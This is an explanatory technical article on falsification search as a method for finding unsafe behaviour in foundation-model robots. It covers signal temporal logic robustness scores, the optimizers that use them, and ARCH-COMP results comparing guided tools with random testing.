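# Falsification search as a method for finding unsafe behaviour in foundation-model robots

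## Foundation-model robots and two ways to test their safety

Falsification is a method for testing computer-controlled machines. The tester writes a safety rule that a program can check, runs the machine in simulation, scores each run by how close it came to breaking the rule, and uses an optimizer to search for conditions that make the machine break it. Engineers developed the method for cars, aircraft and similar systems. Researchers now run related searches on foundation-model robots, whose plans or movements come from a large neural network pretrained on broad data such as text and images. The more familiar test for these robots is the curated benchmark, a fixed set of cases that people choose in advance and run on every model.

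### Planners and vision-language-action models

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of foundation-model robots, divides a robot's software into modules. The planning module takes the instruction $u$ and everything the robot has observed so far, $o_{\le t}$, and produces a plan, $p_t = G(u, o_{\le t})$. The policy module uses the observations and the plan to produce the next action, $a_t = \Pi(o_{\le t}, p_t)$.

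An LLM planner serves only as the planning module. It is a large language model, often one that also accepts images, that turns an instruction such as "clear the counter" into a sequence of steps for other software to carry out. A vision-language-action (VLA) model serves as both modules, mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements.

Google DeepMind has a current example of each design, the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 and the VLA model Gemini Robotics 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register a robot's movement functions, or a whole VLA model, as tools for the planner to call. In one demonstration, the planner has Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, fetch a snack by calling Spot's own functions for walking and gripping. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes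 a humanoid that is told to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and sets it down in the right place. A successor to the VLA model followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA model. One robot can combine both designs, with the planner choosing the steps and the VLA model moving the limbs.

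A planner can produce an unsafe plan before the robot moves. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that works out how to switch off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance. A planner can also misjudge how much of a step is done. Hansen and Xu tested this by having ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of task progress, and it chose the right level 57.4% of the time. That beat earlier models, but a robot that misjudges progress can still cause a spill by pouring before the cup is in place.

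With a VLA model, the error tends to appear in the movement itself. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot correctly sets out to pick up a bag of chips but grips it too hard and crushes the chips. In robots with separate layers, a mismatch between the layers in timing, or in how each represents the scene, can also produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. A tester can catch a bad step in a planner's output by reading it, without running the robot, but can't detect an overly forceful grasp that way.

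These hazards all arise in ordinary use, when the person giving the instruction means no harm. Gong and colleagues' survey deals mainly with deliberate attacks on such robots, which are a separate subject.

### Task failure and unsafe behaviour

Suppose a household robot has to clear a kitchen counter while someone stands there making a sandwich. In one run, it drops a plastic cup on the way to the sink and leaves the job unfinished, but puts nobody at risk. In another, it puts everything away, but sweeps a knife a few centimetres past the person's hand on the way to the drawer. The second run is the dangerous one, even though the robot finished the job and nobody was hurt.

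Monday's run is a task failure because the robot did not finish, while Tuesday's is unsafe behaviour because the robot caused or risked harm. A rollout is one complete run of a robot on one task in one scene, simulated or real, and it can show either fault, both or neither. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) calls the four combinations safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. The plastic cup is an example of a safe failure, and a glass dropped next to bare feet would be an unsafe failure.

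In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that robots often failed tasks by halting or wavering until time ran out, without hitting anything. A count of violations is therefore misleading on its own, because a robot that barely moves will score well. Still, task failures and safety violations tend to occur together. In *SafeManip* (2026), when a safety rule applied, robots broke it roughly 1.7 to 7 times as often in failed rollouts as in successful ones.

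Many studies measure only task failure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard leaderboards for VLA models rank them mainly by whether the robot reached its goal. Of the ten earlier benchmarks that Cui and colleagues compare with their own, eight have no check for physical safety. The usual success check covers only where objects end up, such as whether a knife is in the drawer, and not what happens to a hand along the way. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot moving a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is leaning on the can. The bottle falls, and a conventional checker records a success.

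How much unsafe behaviour a success score hides depends on the tasks and on how strict the safety rules are. About 71% of the successful rollouts in Luo and colleagues' tests were unsafe, but they had deliberately given every task a direct, unsafe route to the goal. Fan and colleagues left existing tabletop tasks unchanged. Fifteen models finished more than 90% of those tasks on average, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of its rollouts. Some of the rules are strict. For example, pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. The figures from both studies show that a high success score does not establish that a robot is safe, but they are not injury rates.

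### The same kitchen, tested two ways

To build a curated benchmark for the knife problem, a tester might design twenty kitchen scenes, each with a knife, a drawer and a simulated hand in a fixed position. Every model runs ten times in each scene, since the same model can move differently from one run to the next. The result is the rate at which the blade came within 10 centimetres of the hand, for example 14 of 200 rollouts, or 7%. Cui and colleagues use a similar method. They replay recorded starting states, run ten trials per task and average over three random seeds. In one of their groups of tasks, hands holding objects are in the robot's way.

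Every model faces the same cases, so their rates can be compared. But the 7% applies only to those twenty scenes. If the robot is dangerous only when the hand rests left of the chopping board and the knife handle points away from the robot, a benchmark without that scene will miss the problem however many times it runs.

A falsification search goes looking for that scene. It needs five things:

1. A simulator. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition: a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes a starting state $x_0$ and an input signal $u$ and returns the behaviour that results, $\mathbf{x} = \mathcal{M}(x_0, u)$. For a foundation-model robot, the model under test sits inside $\mathcal{M}$ and chooses the movements.
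2. A set of adjustable conditions, each with limits. In a car test these might be the throttle and brake over time, which testers often reduce to a handful of values with straight lines between them. In the kitchen they might be the position of the hand, the angle of the knife and the brightness of the lamp.
3. A specification, meaning a safety rule that a program can check on a rollout. Here it is "the blade stays at least 10 centimetres from the hand throughout". Testers usually write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time.
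4. A robustness score, a number for how far the rollout is from breaking the specification. A negative score means that the rule broke. For the knife rule, the score is simply the closest distance between blade and hand, minus 10 centimetres.
5. An optimizer, which uses the scores so far to choose the conditions for the next rollout.

Suppose the blade passes 30 centimetres from the hand in the first rollout, for a score of 20. The optimizer tries other hand positions and finds that the score drops as the hand moves left. It keeps moving the hand left, and the score falls to 8, then 2, then −3, when the blade passes 7 centimetres from the hand. The search stops there and returns a counterexample that an engineer can replay, consisting of one position of the hand, one angle of the knife, and a recording of what the robot did.

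Formally, the goal is to find some $x_0$ and $u$ for which the robustness score $\rho(\varphi, \mathcal{M}(x_0, u))$ of the specification $\varphi$ is below zero. The score seldom changes smoothly with the conditions, so most optimizers used here avoid derivatives and rely only on the scores of cases already tried. This requires many rollouts, many of which are meant to come close to an accident, so the search is run in a simulator. Sinha and colleagues point out that testing safety on real robots is unsafe, slow and expensive.

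A falsification search does not measure the robot's failure rate. The optimizer concentrates its rollouts in the dangerous region, so the share that fail depends on where it looked. The literature also uses the term "falsification rate", which is easily confused with a failure rate. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), for instance, repeated each search 100 times and counted how many searches ended in a violation. That number depends on the search as well as the system and the rule. The textbook function $\mathcal{M}$ returns one behaviour for each input, but a VLA model given the same input may pass the knife at 7 centimetres once and at 15 the next time, so a careful tester reruns a counterexample before drawing conclusions from it.

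Benchmarks and falsification can use the same safety rules. Fan and colleagues wrote their rules in STL and computed robustness scores for every rollout, but they used fixed tasks and no search. The two methods differ in that people choose a benchmark's cases in advance, while in falsification the next case depends on the scores of earlier rollouts.

Falsification is related to several other methods. Random testing draws cases at random and ignores earlier results, which makes it the baseline for any guided search. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes or newly exercised code, usually without measuring how close the program comes to breaking a safety rule. In red teaming, people or other models use their own judgement to provoke bad behaviour, and they need no formal specification. Formal verification proves that no permitted condition breaks the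 specification, whereas a falsification search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. Some tools combine methods. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI, which searches for inputs that lower the robustness score and also keeps inputs that exercise new parts of a controller's behaviour.

### What "more efficient" can mean

A claim that guided search is more efficient can mean that it needs fewer rollouts to reach the first failure, that it finds more failures per rollout, or that it finds more distinct failures for the same testing effort. A method can do well on one of these measures but badly on another. For example, a guided search might find the bad hand position on rollout 12 and spend the next 88 rollouts within a centimetre of it, 80 of them failing. That makes 81 failures, but the engineer has only one problem to fix.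 Random testing might find only four failures in 100 rollouts, the first on rollout 25, but those four might have four different causes.

The rarer failures are, the more rollouts a search can avoid in finding the first one. If a randomly drawn case breaks the rule with probability $p$, random testing needs $1/p$ rollouts on average to find a failure. When $p$ is one in a thousand, that is a thousand rollouts, and good guidance could avoid most of them. At the rates Fan and colleagues measured on ordinary tabletop tasks, it is four to six. Speed to the first failure is therefore a poor way to judge a search when testing today's VLA models against strict everyday rules. To be useful there, a search has to find failures that are rarer or more serious than those random testing readily finds, or that have a different cause.

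The work a search requires is harder to count than its rollouts. People have to write the specification manually and build a simulator in which the hand can move. A curated benchmark also takes work, but testers can reuse it for every later model, whereas they generally have to start a search afresh for each one. To count distinct failures, testers must also decide, because no optimizer can do it for them, whether two near misses are one failure or two when the hand's positions differ by a centimetre.

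## How a graded safety score guides a search

A pass/fail check gives an optimizer very little information. Under the 10-centimetre knife rule, a rollout in which the blade misses the hand by 30 centimetres and one in which it misses by 11 both pass, but their robustness scores of 20 and 1 show that the second was nearly an accident.

*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces this kind of search to a 2009 paper by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, which defined a robustness score for rules about signals over time. Two tools, Breach in 2010 and S-TaLiRo in 2011, then made the method usable for engineers. Both work with models built in Simulink, a program that car and aircraft engineers use to design control systems.

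### From a formula to a number

The smallest statement in STL compares a measured quantity with a limit, for example "speed is at most 120". Its score is the margin, 120 minus the speed. Larger rules combine such statements with a few operators, and each operator has a rule for combining the scores. Writing $\rho(A)$ for the score of statement $A$:

| Formula | It holds when | Its score |
|---|---|---|
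| not $A$ | $A$ does not hold | $-\rho(A)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | both hold | $\min(\rho(A), \rho(B))$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | at least one holds | $\max(\rho(A), \rho(B))$ |
| always $A$, over a time window | $A$ holds at every moment in the window | the minimum of $\rho(A)$ over the window |
| eventually $A$, over a time window | $A$ holds at some moment in the window | the maximum of $\rho(A)$ over the window |

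When a rule joins two parts with "and", its score is the minimum of their scores, because violating either part violates the whole rule. With "or", the score is the maximum, because the rule is violated only if both parts are. "Always" applies "and" across every moment, so it takes the minimum score over time, while "eventually" applies "or" and takes the maximum. A score of exactly zero does not show whether the rollout satisfied the rule.

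Safety rules often have the form "whenever $A$ happens, $B$ must hold". In logic, "if $A$ then $B$" means "not $A$, or $B$", so its score is $\max(-\rho(A), \rho(B))$. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) report in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that most specifications in industry have this form, where $A$ is a trigger and $B$ is the required response.

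*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses the example of a simulated car whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Each test case is a list of ten numbers, seven for the throttle over a 50-second run and three for the brake, with a smooth curve joining the points. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in that window, for a score of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, so the score is about −0.2 and the ten numbers are a counterexample to the rule. The first run is slower within the window because the throttle points are about 8 seconds apart, so the throttle starts closing at about 17 seconds.

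A robot rule works the same way. Take an invented one for a kitchen robot: at all times, if the distance $d$ from blade to hand is under 0.30 metres, then the speed $v$ of the blade is under 0.25 metres per second. The score is

$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d(t) - 0.30,\; 0.25 - v(t)\big).$$

Suppose the blade moves at a steady 0.60 m/s, far above the limit. If its closest approach is 0.50 metres, the score is +0.20. At 0.32 metres the score is +0.02, and at 0.28 metres it is −0.02. A pass/fail check would return pass, pass and fail, but the score already drops from the first rollout to the second, so the search can use it to move towards unsafe behaviour.

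The same formula has two drawbacks. If the blade moves at only 0.10 m/s, the speed part contributes +0.15, and bringing the hand from 0.32 to 0.28 metres leaves the score at +0.15. This is logically correct, since a slow blade is allowed to come close, but the unchanged score gives no guidance to a search that varies only the hand's position. How far the score falls below zero is also a poor measure of harm. At 0.28 metres, a blade moving at 0.60 m/s scores −0.02 and one moving at 0.26 m/s scores −0.01, though the first is moving more than twice as fast.

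### The search loop

Zhang and colleagues write the loop of proposing, simulating and scoring as an algorithm with a budget of $K$ rollouts. The algorithm stops at the first negative score. If the budget runs out first, it reports that it found nothing.

The first round has no earlier scores to guide it. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides a search into two phases. The first phase collects starting cases, mostly at random and without regard to the score. One of the optimizers in Breach also tries "corner" cases, in which every input is at one end of its range. There are 8 corners for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. In the second phase, the optimizer uses the scores to choose new cases. If more throttle has meant a higher peak speed so far, it will tend to propose more throttle.

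Most optimizers treat a case as a list of numbers, without accounting for the order in which they take effect. They can therefore replace a throttle pattern with one that scores better overall but has a worse first few seconds, losing the better opening. Ernst and colleagues avoid this by searching for the best first segment, fixing it, then searching for the best second segment, and so on. With ten possible throttle levels and five segments, this reduces the number of combinations to consider from 100,000 to 50.

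However, a staged search can miss a counterexample that looks safe at first. In the kitchen, a person might draw a hand back from the board, so that the robot speeds up, and then reach in again. The first movement raises the safety score, so a staged search would probably discard the sequence before trying the second.

### Choosing the next case

Simulated annealing keeps one current case and tries random changes to it. It accepts any change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it, but less often as the search goes on. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a dip where the score never falls below zero.

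CMA-ES draws a batch of cases from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. If the lowest scores come when the hand is far left and the lamp is dim, the distribution stretches in that direction. Zhang and colleagues used a batch of about ten and moved each member three times before picking the best. In their experience, CMA-ES beat the other optimizers in Breach.

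Bayesian optimization uses more computation to choose each case. It fits a statistical model that estimates the score of every untried case and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the next rollout on a case where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is large. This suits simulators with slow rollouts, but prediction becomes harder as the number of adjustable conditions grows.

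A surrogate model extends this idea by replacing the simulator for most of the search. The tester trains a model that needs little compute on past rollouts, searches on it, and runs the full simulator only on the cases it marks as dangerous. If the simulation doesn't match the surrogate's prediction, the tester adds the new rollout to the training data and repeats the cycle. The tool FReaK fits a linear model, which is simple enough for the software to calculate which behaviour comes closest to breaking the rule instead of sampling many candidates. But a linear model may describe a robot's change of plan badly, even if it describes a car's acceleration well.

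Tree search builds an input piece by piece and can go back to an earlier branch. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a tree search that starts with the coarsest choices. For a car with a throttle and a brake, those are the four combinations of fully on and fully off. As the search exhausts them, it moves on to half settings, then quarters, so it tries finer inputs only where coarser ones have failed to break the safety rule. It also abandons a branch as soon as no continuation could break the rule, for example because the deadline for the harmful event has passed.

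Reinforcement learning trains an agent to provoke the failure by acting during the rollout. The agent might observe the positions of the blade and the hand, move the hand slightly, and receive a reward whenever the score falls. Training can take a great many rollouts, but it produces a strategy that reacts to the robot, whereas the other optimizers return one fixed case.

A newer option is to use a language model as the optimizer. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a tool that gives the model the rule, the names of the inputs, the ten most recent cases with their scores, and the values at the moment that determined each score. When an input is named "throttle", the model can propose full throttle before the first rollout, whereas a numerical optimizer receives ten unnamed numbers and needs trial and error to find that the first seven make the car go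 faster.

No optimizer is best on every problem, and they all depend on a score that falls as the danger grows.

### When the score points the wrong way

A falling score can lead the search to a case with no violation. Suppose the score drops from 20 to 2 as a hand moves left, then rises again, while the only violation lies on the right, where the robot takes a different route round the chopping board. A search that always moves towards lower scores will settle on the left and miss the violation. Optimizers reduce this risk by using some rollouts to test unexplored cases. In *Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang (2020) names a poor balance between exploring and refining as one of the method's three main weaknesses.

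Zhang also lists as a weakness that ordinary falsification cannot handle constraints on the inputs. Testers can easily set a minimum and maximum for each condition, but some combinations make no sense even when every value is within its limits. In a kitchen scene, an optimizer might reach a negative score by placing the hand inside the kettle, which would not give the tester a useful counterexample.

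The remaining weakness is that the score depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a rule requires both distance and speed to stay within limits, and in one rollout the margins are 0.02 metres and 0.1 metres per second. The score is the smaller number, 0.02, so the search targets the distance margin. If the tester records distance in millimetres instead, the margins become 20 and 0.1, and the search targets the speed margin, even though the robot and the rule are the same. Changing the units never changes the sign of a margin, so it can't turn a pass into a failure, but it can direct the search at the wrong quantity.

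Zhang and colleagues show the same problem with a rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score at each moment is whichever is larger, 4,000 minus the engine speed or the road speed minus 20. The first quantity can run into the thousands and the second only into the tens, so one can hide the other completely. Counting revolutions per hour would change the 4,000 to 240,000 and make the problem worse.

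Dividing each margin by a typical value removes the dependence on units, but a part of a rule that no test could break can still hide changes in another part, even when both use the same units. Suppose a rule says that a gripper must open less than 9 centimetres and that the blade must stay at least 10 centimetres from the hand. If the gripper can physically open only 8 centimetres, the first part can never break, but its margin is 1 in every rollout where the gripper opens fully. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so in those rollouts it is 1 whether the blade passes the hand at 30 centimetres or at 12.

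### Repairs to the score

Zhang and colleagues fix this by not comparing the parts' scores directly. Their method searches separately for a violation of each part of a two-part rule, and divides rollouts between the searches like a gambler choosing between two slot machines. The part whose score has fallen by the larger fraction of its starting value gets more rollouts. If the distance margin has fallen from 20 to 12 millimetres and the speed margin from 0.10 to 0.09, the fractions are 0.4 and 0.1, so distance gets most of the rollouts. The distance fraction would still be 0.4 in metres. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

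An "or" rule needs an extra step, because the robot violates it only by breaking both parts at once. For the blade rule, the search would look only at the moments when the blade is within 0.30 metres of the hand and score the speed at those moments. This works when each part is easy to break separately but both are hard to break at once. If the robot almost never comes within 0.30 metres, there are hardly any moments to score. The method also covers only rules with two parts under a single "always".

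QB-robustness extends the idea to rules with more parts. It computes a graded score for one chosen part and treats the rest as true or false, so it never compares a distance with a speed. The tool ForeSee uses a tree search over the formula's structure to find the part that gives the most useful slope, then runs an ordinary optimizer on that part. Choosing the part uses extra rollouts, which bring no benefit when all the parts have to break together and each is hard to break, because no choice is then much better than the others.

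Another approach changes the arithmetic. The minimum responds only to the worst part at the worst moment, so a second near miss elsewhere in the rollout leaves the score unchanged. Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, tested an additive score. When both parts of an "and" hold, with margins $x$ and $y$, it replaces the minimum with

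$$\frac{1}{1/x + 1/y}.$$

For margins of 0.02 and 0.1, this gives about 0.017. If the second margin shrinks to 0.05, the result drops to about 0.014, whereas the minimum would have stayed at 0.02. The score now gives the optimizer some information about both margins. The additive score still depends on units. If distance is measured in millimetres, the two margins are 20 and 0.1, and the distance has almost no influence on the result.

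The additive score can also rank rollouts wrongly. The additive "always" divides the duration of each stretch of a rollout by its margin, adds up the results and takes the reciprocal of the total. For example, a blade might stay 3 centimetres clear of its limit for 48 seconds of a 50-second rollout and 1 centimetre clear for the other 2 seconds. The total is $48/3 + 2/1 = 18$, which gives a score of about 0.06. In a second rollout, the blade is 10 centimetres clear for 40 seconds, 3 centimetres for 9 seconds and half a centimetre for 1 second. The total is $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$, which gives a score of about 0.11. The second rollout came twice as close to a violation, but it gets the safer score because the blade was 10 centimetres clear for most of the time. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues found that which of the two kinds of score works better depends on both the system and the rule.

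### Flat and noisy scores

None of these repairs helps when the fact itself is yes or no, such as whether bleach is in the food. The score for "bleach is never in the food" then takes just two values, for example +1 and −1. Every safe rollout scores +1, including one where the robot held the open bottle over the pan and one where the bottle never left the cupboard. Because these scores are identical, they can't guide the search, and it does no better than random testing until it happens to find a violation.

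The way a tester writes a rule can create this problem even when graded measurements are available. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues give a car rule with limits on engine speed and road speed, then an equivalent version that uses only the final true/false signal from a Simulink model. The two versions always agree on whether the car passed, but the first can produce many scores and the second only two. Quantities with a few fixed levels, such as the selected gear, fall in between. In the car model of *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, rules about the gear produce scores that stay the same across many inputs, and the language-model optimizer failed completely on two of those rules.

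A tester can sometimes replace a yes/no fact with a measurement of something that leads up to it. For the bleach, that might be the distance from the bottle to the pan, or the angle at which the robot holds the bottle. The optimizer will then lower that measurement, which may not capture the hazard. It could find many scenes in which the robot carries a tightly closed bottle over the pan and none in which bleach reaches the food. An LLM planner's unsafe choices are often yes/no facts too, such as whether the plan includes a forbidden step. For open-ended tasks, someone must first write the formula.

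A VLA model can move differently each time in the same scene, so the optimizer also has to work with a noisy score. Suppose the scores for a scene vary from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and moving the hand lowers the average score by 2 centimetres. If the optimizer compares one rollout from each position, it will rank the two positions in the wrong order about 39% of the time. Averaging 25 rollouts per position reduces that to about 8%, but each comparison then takes 50 rollouts.

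A tester who controls both the simulator and the model can avoid this problem by fixing the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The same scene then gives the same rollout, so the score is steady. But any counterexample the search finds holds for that seed only, so the reruns that check it need to use other seeds.

### When guidance can pay

Even a perfect score saves few rollouts when failures are common. If a random case breaks the rule with probability $p$, the first failure comes on rollout $n$ with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, so random testing takes $1/p$ rollouts on average to find a failure. Any search needs at least one rollout, so guidance can save at most $1/p - 1$ rollouts on average.

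With a failure probability of $p = 0.36$, random testing needs about 3 rollouts on average to find a failure, so even the best conceivable search saves fewer than 2. In practice it would save nothing. If the first batch of CMA-ES is ten roughly random cases, it contains a failure about 99% of the time, and the search ends before the safety score has guided it. With $p = 0.001$, random testing needs 1,000 rollouts on average, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so a search that finds one in 50 saves most of them.

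Guidance also takes time. If each guided rollout takes $c$ times as long as a random one, and the search needs $N$ of them, guidance saves time only when $cN < 1/p$. The language-model optimizer took between 4 and 82 seconds per round on the car problem, depending on the model. That delay matters little if a rollout takes ten minutes, but a great deal if it takes one second. Random tests are also independent, so a laboratory with 100 simulators can run 100 at once. A search that waits for each score before proposing the next case can use only one of them at a time, although CMA-ES can spread a batch across them.

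A guided search needs far fewer rollouts than an unguided one only when failures are rare, but rarity is not enough. If one scene in a thousand leads to bleach in the food and every other scene scores +1, both searches need about 1,000 rollouts. Guidance helps most with rare failures that have near misses around them, such as a collision that happens only when a hand is in one small area.

The tester has some control over $p$, because it depends on the rule and the range of permitted scenes as well as on the robot. If the robot breaks a 10-centimetre rule in a third of random scenes, the tester can lower the limit to 2 centimetres and search for the rarer cases in which the blade almost touches the hand. Keeping the same rule and searching for ever more negative scores is less reliable. Under the blade rule with both distance and speed, the search could settle on a slightly closer pass at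 moderate speed and miss a much faster one. To find the fast passes, the tester has to set a higher speed in the rule.

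## Guided search and random sampling in tool competitions

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for software that tests and verifies computer-controlled machines. The organisers of its falsification category publish results for random testing next to those of the guided tools, which comes close to a contest between the two. If guidance helps mainly when failures are rare, the results should show it.

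Eight tools took part in the 2026 competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated models used to test them. These include a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller, five cars in a row, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a pacemaker, a steam condenser, and a neural network that holds a magnet at a set height. Each model has one or more requirements, written in temporal logic, that the tools try to make it violate. Because most of the searches are partly random, each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

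The teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that broke each requirement. Khandait then replays these inputs through a separate checker, which tests whether they stay within the permitted ranges and actually break the requirement. The checker does not yet support every model, and it has raised some false alarms. On one fuel-control rule, it rejected inputs from the tool ARIsTEO because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range. ARIsTEO's original values were slightly below 61.2, but the file format had rounded them up.

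The competition has two input formats. In the first, each team decides how its inputs may vary over time. In the second, the organisers decide. For example, the car's throttle can change only every five seconds. The 2026 figures below come from the second format, where all the tools search the same space. FalCAuN doesn't support this format, which leaves seven guided tools and the random baseline.

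### Where guidance made a difference

The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those successful trials.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | ATheNA | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: the car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 0 | 10 (1) |
| AT53: after shifting into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) |
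| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (294) | 9 (317) |
| CC2: the gap between the last two cars keeps opening to at least 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (84) | 10 (1.1) |
| CC4: that gap keeps opening to at least 8 and holds for 5 seconds | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | 1 (557) | no entry |
| CCx: all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds | 6 (397) | 10 (40) | 10 (102) | 3 (47) | no entry |
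| PM: the pacemaker fires 8 to 15 times in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | no entry | 0 | 10 (130) | 10 (5) |

AT1 favours guided search the most. Random testing found no violation in any of its ten trials, a total of 15,000 simulations. To break the rule, the car needs nearly full throttle and hardly any brake for most of the 20 seconds, which in this format requires four throttle settings and four brake settings to be right at once. If each had to fall in the best tenth of its range, one random draw in 100 million would succeed. But each increase in throttle raises the top speed, so a guided search can use changes in the score to move towards a violation.

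CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, came next with about 31 simulations. Most tools score a rollout only when it ends, but CRLFal also monitors the unfinished rollout, estimates how much the behaviour so far has contributed to violating the requirement, and rewards its agent accordingly. Its results cover the 16 requirements on the transmission and the row of cars. With a limit of 100 simulations per trial, it found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of them. It was slower than random testing on three requirements, and on those random testing needed 21 simulations or fewer.

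By contrast, a random input breaks AT53 about two times in three, so a guided search can save almost no simulations. FlexiFal took 75 simulations on this rule because it has to collect data to train a surrogate model before it can search. Random inputs break AT2, which caps the engine speed for ten seconds, less often, but random testing still did better than five of the seven guided tools, needing 19 simulations on average.

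The results on AT6b are harder to interpret. To violate this requirement, the car has to reach a speed of 50 within 8 seconds while the engine keeps turning slowly, so extra throttle raises the speed but can push the engine over its limit. Random testing succeeded in all ten trials, but it needed 472 simulations on average. ARIsTEO succeeded in four trials and Ψ-TaLiRo, which uses Bayesian optimization, in six. ATheNA and GLLMPro each succeeded in nine, which is no real difference from ten with only ten trials. CRLFal needed about a ninth as many simulations as random testing. Whether guided search beat random testing on AT6b therefore depended on the tool.

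ForeSee was built for rules like AT6b, which combines engine speed with road speed, and it found a violation in every trial. But it failed in all ten trials on CC2, where random testing needed a dozen simulations to find a violation.

In the fixed format, random testing succeeded in all ten trials on 15 requirements and in some trials on three more. It failed completely on AT1, CC4 and two fuel-control rules. ForeSee found a violation after an average of 2.5 simulations on one of those fuel rules and after one simulation on the other, too few for the robustness scores to have guided its search. ARIsTEO's rounding trouble suggests an explanation, because its violating inputs lay at the very edge of the throttle range, where random samples seldom land but an optimizer may well start. Some of the gap between guided tools and random testing therefore probably comes from a better first guess,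 not from the robustness score.

In 2026, no tool with a result for the steam condenser broke its rule, which requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. This does not show that the condenser is safe, because the surrogate-based tool FReaK, which did not enter that year, had broken the same rule a year earlier. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) records that FReaK did so in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. These trials used the freer input format, in which every other guided tool with a result found no violation. A tester who had only the other tools would not have known that a violation existed.

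### Why there is no winner

Khandait and colleagues decline to name an overall winner because they found that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others. The results support this judgement, and the numbers are also less comparable than they look.

The averages include only successful trials. On CCx, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random testing 397, but ATheNA succeeded in three trials and random testing in six. If every failed trial used its full 1,500 simulations, random testing did better by this measure: it ran about 1,400 simulations for each violation it found, while ATheNA ran about 3,550.

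The tools' simulation budgets also differ. CRLFal stopped at 100 simulations per trial. Ψ-TaLiRo had 1,500 but spread them over all of a model's requirements, so the ten transmission rules shared a budget that other tools used for each rule separately. This partly explains its poor result on AT6b. FlexiFal's team chose the size of its training set by trial and error for these problems, and the table doesn't count the simulations used for that tuning.

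ATheNA raises a larger question about what counts as effort. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, combine the automatic robustness score $f_a$ with a score $f_m$ that an engineer writes by hand:

$$f = p\,f_a + (1-p)\,f_m.$$

For a rule that limits a car's speed, the engineer might set $f_m$ to the average brake minus the average throttle. The optimizer lowers $f$, so it moves towards inputs with a lot of throttle and little brake, regardless of the robustness score. In the team's own experiments, on 39 combinations of a requirement and an input format, the optimizer found 7.9% and 11.9% more failures with two versions of the mixed score than with the automatic score alone.

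For the competition, the ATheNA team reverse-engineered the models and wrote a separate hint for each requirement. Some hints nearly specify a failing input. The one for AT51, a rule about first gear, steers the search toward throttle settings near 35%, 0% and 50%, and gives the robustness score no weight. ATheNA still needed 86 simulations on AT51, compared with 21 for random testing, and it failed in every trial on AT1 despite a hint that steered the search toward high throttle and low brake. Nobody could write such hints for a VLA model by reading its billions of parameters, but a tester could still write hints about the scene, for instance by favouring hand positions near the robot's route to the drawer.

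### Language models as the search engine

A language model can supply hints of this kind without an engineer. GLLMPro, new in 2026, gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier tests. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and only the rest count as simulations.

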